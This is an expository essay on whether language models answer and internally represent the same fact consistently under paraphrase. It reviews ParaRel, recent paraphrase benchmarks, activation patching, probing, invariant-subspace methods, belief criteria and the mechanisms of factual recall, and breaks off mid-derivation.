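# Whether language models represent a fact the same way when the question is reworded

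## How a model is asked for a fact, and how often rewording changes the answer

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, it learns many facts. For example, it will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact as a record. The information behind the answer is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but researchers still disagree about what form it takes there. One way to investigate this is to ask for the same fact in different words and see whether the answer changes.

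Rewording a question quite often changes a model's answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave the model BERT-large three sentences about Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman from Amsterdam, and left the place blank in each. The model filled in Amsterdam for "Adriaan Pauw was born in ...", Madagascar for "Adriaan Pauw is native to ...", and Luxembourg for "Adriaan Pauw is a ...-born person".

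The model may never have stored the fact, and may have guessed Amsterdam correctly from a Dutch-looking name. It may have stored the fact in a form tied to the phrase "was born in". Or it may have stored the fact in a form that would work for all three sentences, but "is native to" fails to retrieve it. All of these explanations fit the three answers equally well, so choosing between them requires looking at what happens inside the model.

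### From the prompt to the answer

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A wording is any way of stating the fact or asking for it.

The model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer keeps the hidden state h that it receives and adds to it in two steps:

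h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (output of the feed-forward block)

Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head at the word "is" can copy something forward from the position of "France". The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) works on each position by itself. It consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, neuron i compares the hidden state with a fixed vector kᵢ and, to the degree that the two match, adds another fixed vector vᵢ:

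output = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · h′) vᵢ

Here f is a function that lets strong matches through and damps the rest, and the kᵢ and vᵢ are weights. Many researchers look for facts in these neurons because some kᵢ could match a hidden state that means "capital of France", and the corresponding vᵢ could then push the output towards "Paris".

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position before the answer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The hidden state at this position is called the context state. Any information in the prompt that affects the first token of the answer must be in the context state by the last layer.

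A model processes two wordings of a question with the same weights, but the wordings enter as different vectors, often with different numbers of tokens, so their hidden states differ from the start. Researchers disagree about whether those states later come to represent the fact in the same way and, if so, at what point in the model.

Researchers studying this question often use three tools. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

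In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from the other. If the answer changes to match the other run's answer, the inserted state contained information that the answer depends on.

The logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. This gives only a rough estimate of which answer the model favours at each depth, because middle-layer hidden states may not be in the format the final conversion requires.

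### What counts as a rewording

A paraphrase rewords a question but keeps its meaning, language and task. Studies of "robustness" often group paraphrases with other kinds of changes, which can make a model fail for quite different reasons.

Changing the format of a question changes the task. A model may have to complete a sentence, answer an open question, pick from several options or judge a statement true or false. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it, but its choice can also depend on how the options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models of 70 to 120 billion parameters with reworded answer options. Rewording only the correct option raised their scores by 5 to 9 points.

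Translating a question replaces nearly all its tokens, sometimes including the subject's name, and the fact may appear often in the training text in one language and hardly ever in another. A model that fails in Spanish may have been trained on too little Spanish text about the subject.

Negating a statement changes its meaning, so the correct response changes too. Elazar and colleagues give the pair "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...", which a model should not complete the same way. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A method that fails on negated statements may therefore still work on paraphrased ones.

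Context added to a prompt can supply an answer that competes with the one the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models with context that contradicted what they had learned. In Pythia models, changing the words that framed the question could shift the share of answers that followed the context by 80 percentage points or more. This effect concerns which source the models followed and leaves open how they store the fact.

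An indirect description of a subject is easily mistaken for a paraphrase. "The city where Adriaan Pauw was born" and "the city where the man who held such-and-such an office was born" have the same answer, but the second also requires the model to work out who the man was. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) separates the two by giving each test question one variant in entirely different words and another that describes the subject through a property or event. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces the subject indirectly through context, in several languages, so it covers much more than paraphrase.

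### ParaRel

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel and used it to make the first large measurement of the effect of paraphrase alone. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. For example, "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]" express the same relation. The patterns came from two earlier collections, from searches of Wikipedia and from the annotators' knowledge of English, and experts reviewed all of them. In a separate check, graduate students agreed in 95.5% of cases that the supposed paraphrases were paraphrases.

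The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in several sizes. These are masked language models, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence using the text on both sides of it, whereas later chat models only continue a text. The researchers inserted subjects from a database of facts into the patterns, and each model chose the object from a list of candidates, which for a birthplace contained only places. They calculated the consistency score on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. A relation with n patterns gives n(n−1)/2 pairs of patterns for each fact, and the score is the percentage of pairs on which the model chose the same object, whether or not it was correct.

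BERT-large scored highest, at 61.1%, so two randomly chosen wordings of the same fact led it to different answers about four times in ten. The small version of ALBERT scored lowest, at 49.8%. BERT-large's score varied widely between relations, with 92% on capitals and 44% on ownership. Even small changes in wording often changed its answer. It scored 67.5% on pairs of patterns that differed only in syntax, and still only 78.7% on pairs that kept the same syntax and word choice but differed in things like tense and word order.

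A high consistency score means little by itself. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always names the most common object for a relation, whatever the subject. It is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Likewise, finding that a model's internal state stays the same under paraphrase is meaningful only if that state also differs between facts.

Measured accuracy depends on how many wordings a model must get right. BERT-large found the right object for 48.1% of facts with the standard pattern, 65.7% with at least one pattern, and 29.5% with all of them. The researchers took the facts that the models got wrong with every pattern as evidence that the models had not stored a large part of the database. The 36.2% of facts that BERT-large got right with only some patterns are harder to interpret. Some of those correct answers will be guesses, since guessing correctly is easier when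 the list of candidates is short.

They also examined the last layer's hidden states at the position of the blank, which serve as the context state in these models. Sentences about the same subject, such as France, mostly did not lie close together when phrased differently, which suggests that knowledge of the subject does not dominate these vectors. In a two-dimensional plot for the capital relation, the points grouped by pattern, and a clustering algorithm run on the vectors produced groups that matched the patterns better than the subjects or the objects.

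BERT-large is highly consistent on the plotted relation, so hidden states that lay far apart still led to the same answer. Across relations, the strength of the clustering had almost no correlation with consistency, except in one variant of BERT. The clustering is therefore not enough to conclude that each wording has its own copy of the fact. Elazar and colleagues suggest that most of the distance between two hidden states reflects features of the sentence that do not affect the answer, and that only part of the hidden state determines it. They could not identify that part with their method.

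### A measurement from 2026

ParaRel's models are small and old, and they fill blanks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put open questions to 13 models that generate text freely: four from OpenAI, up to GPT-4.1, and nine open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two of their four benchmarks concern facts. SimpleQA asks short questions with one right answer, most of them hard, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. (The other two test mathematics, where rewording may upset the reasoning and not the recall of anything.)

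GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "sound casual". The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Each remaining paraphrase had to pass two checks that it kept the original meaning, one by GPT-4.1-mini and one by a separate model that tests whether each sentence implies the other. Human annotators agreed with the result for 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs they saw and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The models answered with deterministic decoding, so a change of answer could not come from random choice among likely tokens. A panel of four models graded every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

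Percentage of questions answered correctly, from Faghih and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Model | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | At least one paraphrase | Every wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
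| TruthfulQA | Llama-3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 13.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

Paraphrasing questions hardly changes average accuracy, but it can change whether a model answers a particular question correctly. GPT-4.1 was right in some wordings and not in others for about 24% of the SimpleQA questions. The majority vote over the paraphrases lost the correct answer on 11.3% of the questions the model had answered correctly in the original wording, and gained it on 7.2% of those it had not. These losses and gains each come to a little over 4% of all questions, so they nearly cancel. Accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote.

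Rewording a question sometimes improves a model's answers and sometimes worsens them. Public benchmarks leak into training data, and a model that had only memorized the published questions should do worse on reworded ones and seldom better. Memorized wordings may explain some of the losses, as Faghih and colleagues allow, but they can't explain the gains.

The gains may show knowledge that the original wording failed to reach, but this is harder to establish. Faghih and colleagues think they do, because a model that can write anything at all rarely hits on the right answer by chance. This argument seems right for an obscure surname but weaker for a year or a country, especially when the model gets several attempts at each question. GPT-4o also made no attempt at 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, so a paraphrase that produces the right answer may only have made the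 model more likely to attempt one. For GPT-4.1 the share is 11.7%, which makes its figures safer to rely on. Finally, a model may give two candidate answers almost equal probability, which deterministic decoding hides, and nearly any change to the prompt could then switch its answer.

The figures for "every wording" also have a weakness, because a single faulty paraphrase lowers them. If 3% of paraphrases, distributed at random, changed the meaning, a question with eight paraphrases would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one faulty paraphrase. Stricter filtering on one of the mathematics benchmarks left the pattern of results intact, but the researchers did not report the same test for the factual benchmarks. The true share of facts that GPT-4.1 gives correctly in every wording is probably somewhat above 25%.

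Larger models were more consistent across rewordings, and so were models that wrote out a chain of reasoning first. On TruthfulQA, the gap between the share of questions Qwen-3 32B answered correctly in at least one paraphrase and the share it answered correctly in every wording was 31 points without reasoning and 18 with it, though the test with reasoning used fewer questions (275, compared with 388).

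All 13 models are older than GPT-5, which has been tested in a different way. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that provoke wrong answers, while a judge model rejected any that changed the meaning. Of the questions GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got between 6% and 10% wrong, depending on the benchmark, when given a single such paraphrase, and between 15% and 26% wrong on at least one of five. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model the paraphraser was trained to mislead, the figures were 38% to 48% and 82% to 87%. Ordinary users would meet such failures less often, because these paraphrases were designed to cause them. Still, the results show that the problem is smaller in a stronger model but remains.

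In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared questions that closely follow the text of Wikipedia with natural rephrasings of them. In 104 statistical tests on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, they found no significant effect of phrasing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because the tests compared whole distributions of scores. Those can match even when rewording raises the scores on some questions and lowers them on others, just as GPT-4.1's gains and losses cancel out. The finding is good evidence that neither style of question is harder overall, but it provides little evidence about whether a model will still get a particular fact right after a particular rewording.

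### Three views of what happens inside

One view is that a model stores each fact once, and its layers convert every wording of a question into the same internal query. A second is that the model stores a fact separately for different wordings, which retrieve it from different neurons, heads or weights. The third is that all wordings share one stored fact, but only some produce hidden states that can retrieve it.

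## What it means for an internal state to stay the same under rewording

All three views are claims about whether something inside the model stays the same when someone rewords a question, but "the same" can mean several things. The two wordings may produce similar hidden states. The model may use the same parameters (neurons, heads or weights) to answer both. Or replacing the hidden state from one wording with the hidden state from the other may leave the answer unchanged. Any of these can be true when the others are false, so evidence for one isn't by itself evidence for another.

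### Similar states, shared parameters, interchangeable effects

Two internal states are similar if their vectors are close together. Researchers often compare the states at the last token, because paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens and every prompt has a last token.

Shared parameters are harder to define. A model runs every prompt through all its weights, so a neuron counts as "used" only if it contributes enough to matter for the answer. How much two wordings share therefore depends on how large a contribution the researcher requires.

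Activation patching tests whether two states are interchangeable. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", replaces its state with the one from "France has its capital in", and checks that the model still answers Paris. Inserting the state from a prompt about Spain should change the answer to Madrid. If it doesn't, the replaced state may not affect the answer. The test is informative at layers before the last. After the last layer, the context state completely determines the next token, so replacing it always gives the other prompt's output, and interchangeability means only that the two answers agree.

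The similarity of two hidden states doesn't determine whether they lead to the same answer. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and two wordings produce (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). If the sign of the second number determines whether the later layers output Paris or Lyon, the answers differ even though the states are almost identical. Now suppose the states are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the later layers use only the first number. These vectors point in nearly opposite directions, but swapping them doesn't change the answer. BERT-large's states for capitals may have been like this second case, since they grouped by sentence pattern while the answers mostly agreed.

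Whether two wordings use the same parameters is independent of whether their internal states are similar or interchangeable. Two neurons in a feed-forward block can have the same output vector vᵢ. If one wording activates neuron 1 and the other activates neuron 2, the block adds the same vector. When that vector is large compared with the other differences between the two states, the resulting states are similar and probably interchangeable, although different neurons produced them. Conversely, two wordings can activate the same two neurons, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 3. If the first neuron pushes the output towards Paris and the second towards Lyon, the answers differ.

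In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonym and translation, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few example pairs and then a word to complete, in one of three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple choice. The researchers ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first used patching, in which they inserted a head's average output from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The second ranked a head higher if its outputs were similar across prompts that shared a relation, whatever their format.

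The rankings shared four of their top 20 heads in one model, one in each of two others, and none in Llama 3.1 70B. For the same relation, the summed outputs of the causally important heads were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Yet patching from one format into another identified the same heads, so these heads were causally important in different formats even though they produced very different vectors.

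Opiełka and colleagues also added the vectors to the hidden state in a new prompt that mixed antonym pairs with French translations and ended with "salty". The "antonym" vector from the causally important heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it came from open-ended English prompts. When it came from multiple-choice prompts, it mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The corresponding vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points for open-ended prompts and 35 points for multiple-choice prompts. So these heads do influence the answer, but they had little effect when the prompt didn't contain examples of the relation.

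This is strong evidence that similarity and causal importance can diverge, but weaker evidence about single facts. A multiple-choice prompt also requires a different kind of output, so some of the difference between formats comes from the task itself. Paraphrases require the same kind of output, so similarity and causal importance might diverge much less across them.

### Close across paraphrases, apart across facts

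An internal state is paraphrase-invariant if it changes little when a question is reworded but does change when the question asks for a different fact. Without the second condition, a state that was identical for every question would qualify. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases and x₃ asks for a different fact, the distance between the states of x₁ and x₂ must be small compared with the distance between the states of x₁ and x₃. Only the relative size of these distances matters, because the scale of hidden states differs from layer to layer.

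The difficulty of this test depends largely on x₃. A question about the official language of France is easy to tell from one about the longest river in South America, so a state that recorded only the topic would pass. Questions about the currency of France or the official language of Spain are much better comparisons, because each changes one part of the fact and keeps the other.

Many studies measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

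cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two unrelated sentences might score nearly as high as two paraphrases, so a score of 0.95 for the paraphrases is not enough to show invariance.

If hidden states pointed in random directions, two vectors of 4,096 numbers would have a cosine similarity of about zero, typically within 0.016 of it. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average similarities in actual models far above this baseline. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a small number of "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity of any two tokens. For example, if two sentences had the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), their cosine similarity would be 0.99.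 Removing the shared 10, which carries no information about either sentence, would reduce it to 0.

Shared words can also make hidden states similar. "What is the official language of France?" and "What is the official flower of France?" have six of their seven words in common but ask for different facts. "Identify the language that serves as the official one in France" asks for the same fact as the first question in quite different words. If hidden states mostly recorded words, the first two would have more similar states than the two that ask for the same fact. Subtracting the average hidden state removes much of the direction that all the states share, but only comparisons with questions that look just as similar and ask for other facts can control for shared words.

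### Searching for directions that paraphrases leave alone

Only part of the hidden state needs to stay the same. Some directions in it might record the wording while others record the meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) developed a method for finding the directions that record meaning. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each built around an original question or request. Each group contains 20 paraphrases of the original and 20 sentences with a different meaning, 10 that stay close to the topic and 10 that move to another. The three France questions above about language and flower come from this dataset. The researchers used nine open-weight models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

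For each sentence they took the hidden state z at the last token. They then computed how far each paraphrase shifts that state from the original's, Δz_sp, and how far each sentence with a changed meaning shifts it, Δz_sc. From n paraphrases and m changed sentences they formed two covariance matrices:

S_sp = (1/n) Σ Δz_sp Δz_spᵀ

S_sc = (1/m) Σ Δz_sc Δz_scᵀ

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀ S_sp v is the average squared shift along v under paraphrase, and vᵀ S_sc v is the same under a change of meaning. A direction that records meaning and ignores wording should make the ratio of the two large:

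λ(v) = (vᵀ S_sc v) / (vᵀ S_sp v)

The directions that make this ratio largest are solutions of a generalized eigenvalue problem:

S_sc v = λ S_sp v

The researchers fitted each group's directions to ten paraphrases and ten changed sentences, and kept the rest for testing. Ten shifts span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state, so the denominator is zero along most directions. They therefore replaced S_sp with S_sp + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number.

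They usually kept the 32 directions with the largest λ. With U as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the state splits into two parts:

z_inv = U Uᵀ z

z_nuis = z − z_inv

The first is the projection onto the "invariant subspace", and the second is everything else, which should mostly reflect wording. (Ten changed sentences can give at most ten directions a λ above zero, so at least 22 of the 32 owe nothing to the contrast. Using 1, 10 or 32 directions made little difference to the results.)

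In the Llama example that Dasgupta and colleagues present, the largest λ values rise with depth, and the clearest separation is in the middle and later layers. Another of their measurements fits this pattern less well. They averaged the states in each of two groups and computed the share of the squared distance between the averages that lies outside the invariant subspace. In Llama, this share was only 0.25% after layer 1 and 0.85% at layer 15. A single layer can do little to process a question's meaning, so differences in vocabulary between the two topics may be enough to produce a low value.

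They then tested whether the invariant part affects the output. At the last token, they replaced either z_inv or z_nuis with the corresponding part from another sentence, a "donor", and let the remaining layers run. They measured the change in the probabilities for the next token by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Averaged over the four layers with the largest λ, the results for Llama-3-8B were:

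| Donor sentence | Invariant part replaced | Remainder replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| Different group | 0.986 | 0.072 to 0.079 |

The other models showed a similar pattern. Replacing the invariant part had roughly eight to ten times as much effect when the donor had a different meaning as when it was a paraphrase. Replacing the remainder produced no such increase. Oddly, a remainder from an unrelated group disturbed the output less than one from a paraphrase. The researchers also acknowledge that the remainder probably still contains some meaning.

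### Whether the model recalls facts with such a subspace

Finding the subspace is not enough evidence by itself, because for any 20 linearly independent shifts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even random ones, there is a direction along which ten have no component and the other ten do. The result is meaningful because the directions also worked on sentences held back for testing. But those sentences came from the same group as the ones used to find the subspace. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a separate subspace for each group and claim only local structure, so their results don't show that the model has a general set of directions for identifying facts.

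The interventions come closer to answering the question, and I expect the effect of meaning in them is real, but they have two gaps. The first is that the researchers chose directions along which paraphrases barely move the state. Replacing the invariant part of the state with the same part from a paraphrase therefore changes the state only slightly, which will usually change the output only slightly too. Moving the state equally far in random directions would show how much of the contrast comes from the size of the change.

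The other gap is that they measured KL divergence, which shows that the probabilities changed but not that they changed to the donor's answer. If the model recalls facts with this subspace, moving the invariant part from the question about France's official language into the question about its currency should make the model answer "French". KL divergence could also rise because the change disrupted the model's computation. In addition, the first token after a question may be a line break or "The", which gives no information about the fact.

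Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that replacing only part of a state can also mislead, because it can change the output through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose prompt A produces the state (1, 0), prompt B produces (−1, 0), and the later layers read only the second number. The prompts differ only in the first number, so this difference doesn't affect the output. Replacing B's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with A's gives (0, 1). This changes the output because the second number is now 1, even though the model doesn't use that number to tell the prompts apart.

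Copying A's whole state into B's run would have left the second number at 0. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of any partial replacement with the effect of replacing the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, copying along (1, 1) changes the second number by +1, copying along (1, −1) changes it by −1, and copying the whole state changes it by 0. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest of the state has an opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along a direction trained to change the model's verdict on a film review moved the answer three times as far as copying the complete final state.

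Dasgupta and colleagues' directions are less exposed to this problem because they were chosen from the hidden states alone, not trained to produce large effects. The researchers also intervened on the state that passes between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely than inside a feed-forward block. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether Makelov and colleagues' own case is an illusion. The interventions are reasonable evidence that the models separate meaning from wording around a given question, but whether that separation determines which fact the model recalls remains untested.

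### A probe in two dimensions

A probe trained on statements in one wording may fail on another wording for quite different reasons. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. In wording A, true statements produce (1, 2) and false ones produce (−1, −2). In wording B, true statements produce (1, −2) and false ones produce (−1, 2).

A probe along (1, 2) adds the first number to twice the second and classifies a statement as true if the result is positive. It is right every time on wording A, where it gives 5 for true and −5 for false, but wrong every time on wording B, where it gives −3 for true and 3 for false. A probe along (1, 0), which uses only the first number, is right on both wordings. Cosine similarity would also mislead here, since A's true state has a similarity of −0.6 to B's true state and 0.6 to B's false state.

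Dasgupta and colleagues' method would find the better probe. Changing the wording shifts the state by (0, −4) or (0, 4), and changing the truth value shifts it by (−2, −4) or (−2, 4). The average squared shift in the first number is 0 for wording and 4 for truth; in the second, it is 16 for both. So the ratio λ is very large for (1, 0) and about 1 for (0, 1).

If B's true statements instead produce (−1, −2) and its false ones (1, 2), a probe trained on B can still classify them perfectly. But any direction that is right on A is wrong on B, because each truth value produces exactly opposite states in the two wordings.

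Finally, let true and false statements in B both produce (1, −2). No probe can tell them apart, because nothing in this state differs.

| B's true state | B's false state | Probe (1, 2) on B | Best probe trained on B | Direction that works on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | always wrong | always right | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | always wrong | always right | none |
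| (1, −2) | (1, −2) | right half the time | right half the time | none |

The original probe could fail for three reasons: the researcher chose a poor direction, the model encodes truth differently in the two wordings, or this state doesn't contain the truth value. The probe gives the same result in the first two cases, but the researcher can tell them apart by training a new probe on B and then one on both wordings. Even the third explanation applies only to one layer and position, and the information may be elsewhere in the model. With real data, a probe that looks for a single direction may also miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

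However, a direction that works on two wordings is weak evidence of a common code. If B's true state were (2, −1) and its false one (−2, 1), A's and B's truth directions would be at right angles, but a probe along (3, 1) would still give 5 for every true statement and −5 for every false one. Separate directions are easy to combine like this in thousands of dimensions. A stronger test is to try the probe on a third wording it wasn't trained on.

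Real models show something similar to the first version of the example. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes one direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, and another that also separates them but points the opposite way when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can mix the two, just as (1, 2) mixes (1, 0) and (0, 1). This finding is about negation, so it doesn't show that the same holds for paraphrases.

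### Why rewording matters for belief

Some researchers want to find out what a model believes, and for them a state that changes with the wording is a problem of principle. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris and France, and it shouldn't depend on the sentence that expresses it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this part of a set of four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like:

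- Accuracy: what a researcher reads from it should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, cover combinations of sentences, and give the same result for sentences with the same meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work across subject matters.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

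All four criteria come in degrees. Stability under rewording is part of coherence. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement. If the two sentences yielded different beliefs, it would be unclear what the model believed about the cup and the dog. A measurement that depends on such differences would also be of little use for predicting what the model will do.

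Coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's own beliefs, because other properties also satisfy it. For example, the property "most Westerners believe this" could stay the same under every paraphrase. The criterion of use helps exclude such properties because it requires evidence from interventions.

None of the four criteria requires the model to use the same neurons or weights for every wording. A model could store a fact separately for different phrasings and still have a belief-like representation, as long as the separate versions led to a state that meets the criteria. The second version of the two-dimensional example fits the criteria less well, because Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction as a different way of decoding the state, although they discuss this for different subject matters, not paraphrases.

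One objection is that people don't meet the requirement either. Someone may know where the cup is and still answer wrongly when the question is long and convoluted. We would naturally conclude that they misunderstood the question, not that they lacked the belief. A model might likewise hold a belief that some wordings fail to bring out, as in the third view of factual recall. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a model be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful, but they set no threshold. Restricting the requirement to sentences the model understands would help, but a wrong answer is often the main evidence that the model misunderstood.

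A more basic objection is that belief may not need a single internal representation. On many philosophical accounts, what someone believes depends on their choices and behaviour, however their brain produces them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth in a piecemeal way and so have beliefs in some sense. They defend their criteria as practical ones for researchers who could inspect a model's internals but had little behaviour to study. The shortage of behaviour has been a weaker reason since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks with tools. The practical argument for a uniform representation still holds, because a researcher who needs a new probe for every wording can't use probes to check an answer they don't already know.

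## The case for one stored fact behind every wording

On the first view, rewording a question changes how the model reaches a fact but not which fact it retrieves. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that prompts expressing the same fact should share the neurons that express it, whatever other neurons they activate. Researchers who study models that generate text tend to describe the subject's name as a key that retrieves what the model has learned about the subject, while the other words in the prompt determine which piece of that information becomes the answer.

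### From the subject's name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how facts are recalled in GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters and 28 layers). It uses about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. For example, one prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the correct completion is "Apple". The paper describes three steps in this recall.

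In the first, information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so this is the first position where the whole name is available. The researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden state there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in a set of uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at this position cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention heads cut it by less than 30%. The early feed-forward blocks therefore seem to supply most of this information.

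The second step brings the relation to the final position. The researchers used "attention knockout", which prevents one position from attending to another over a range of layers. Blocking the final position from attending to the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from attending to the subject reduced the probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. The final position therefore receives the relation first and the subject information afterwards.

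In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues converted the output of the attention heads at the final position into token scores. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, the highest-scoring token in at least one layer was the answer the model went on to give. The figure for GPT-2 fell to 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent item.

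Some of these heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights link a token in the subject's name directly to the answer. The early feed-forward blocks and the later attention heads may each hold part of the fact, so the first view requires only that every wording use the same parts, not that the fact be stored in one place.

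The pathway is well supported for these two models but probably doesn't describe all recall in them, since nearly a third of GPT-2's prompts showed no extraction by attention. Other models may rely on different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual recall depends most on early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models, but more on attention in models based on Qwen.

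### What different wordings must share

Part of the case for a shared core follows from the architecture alone. The prompts "Adriaan Pauw was born in" and "Adriaan Pauw is native to" are identical up to the end of the name, and no position can use information from later ones. Their hidden states at the last token of "Pauw" are therefore the same at every layer. Any information the model has gathered about him at that token is available under both wordings, and only how the model uses it afterwards can differ.

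Rewording a prompt can change the hidden state at the subject in BERT, because BERT reads the text on both sides of every position. This can also happen in a left-to-right model when the relation comes before the subject, as in "The birthplace of Adriaan Pauw is". Geva and colleagues analysed subject-first and relation-first prompts separately and found that subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both. This suggests that the pathway doesn't depend on word order, but the finding doesn't show whether the subject's hidden state contains the same information in both cases.

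However, "Adriaan Pauw died in" also begins with his name, so it produces the same hidden state at "Pauw" as the two questions about his birth. That state is the same whichever fact about him follows, so it doesn't count as paraphrase-invariant. For the view to hold, "was born in" and "is native to" must also make the final position extract the same attribute. Geva and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they compare positions and layers within a prompt.

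The argument also covers only wordings that use the same name for the subject. "Holland" and "the Netherlands" enter the model as different tokens, so the model would have to gather the same information from both.

### Relations as approximately linear maps

If every wording gives access to the same information about the subject, the relation words must select the right part of it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that this selection is often surprisingly simple. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, c the rest of the prompt, and o the final hidden state, from which the model reads the answer. The layers in between compute some complicated function:

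o = F(s, c)

Near a particular subject state s₀, a first-order Taylor approximation replaces this function with a matrix and a constant vector:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

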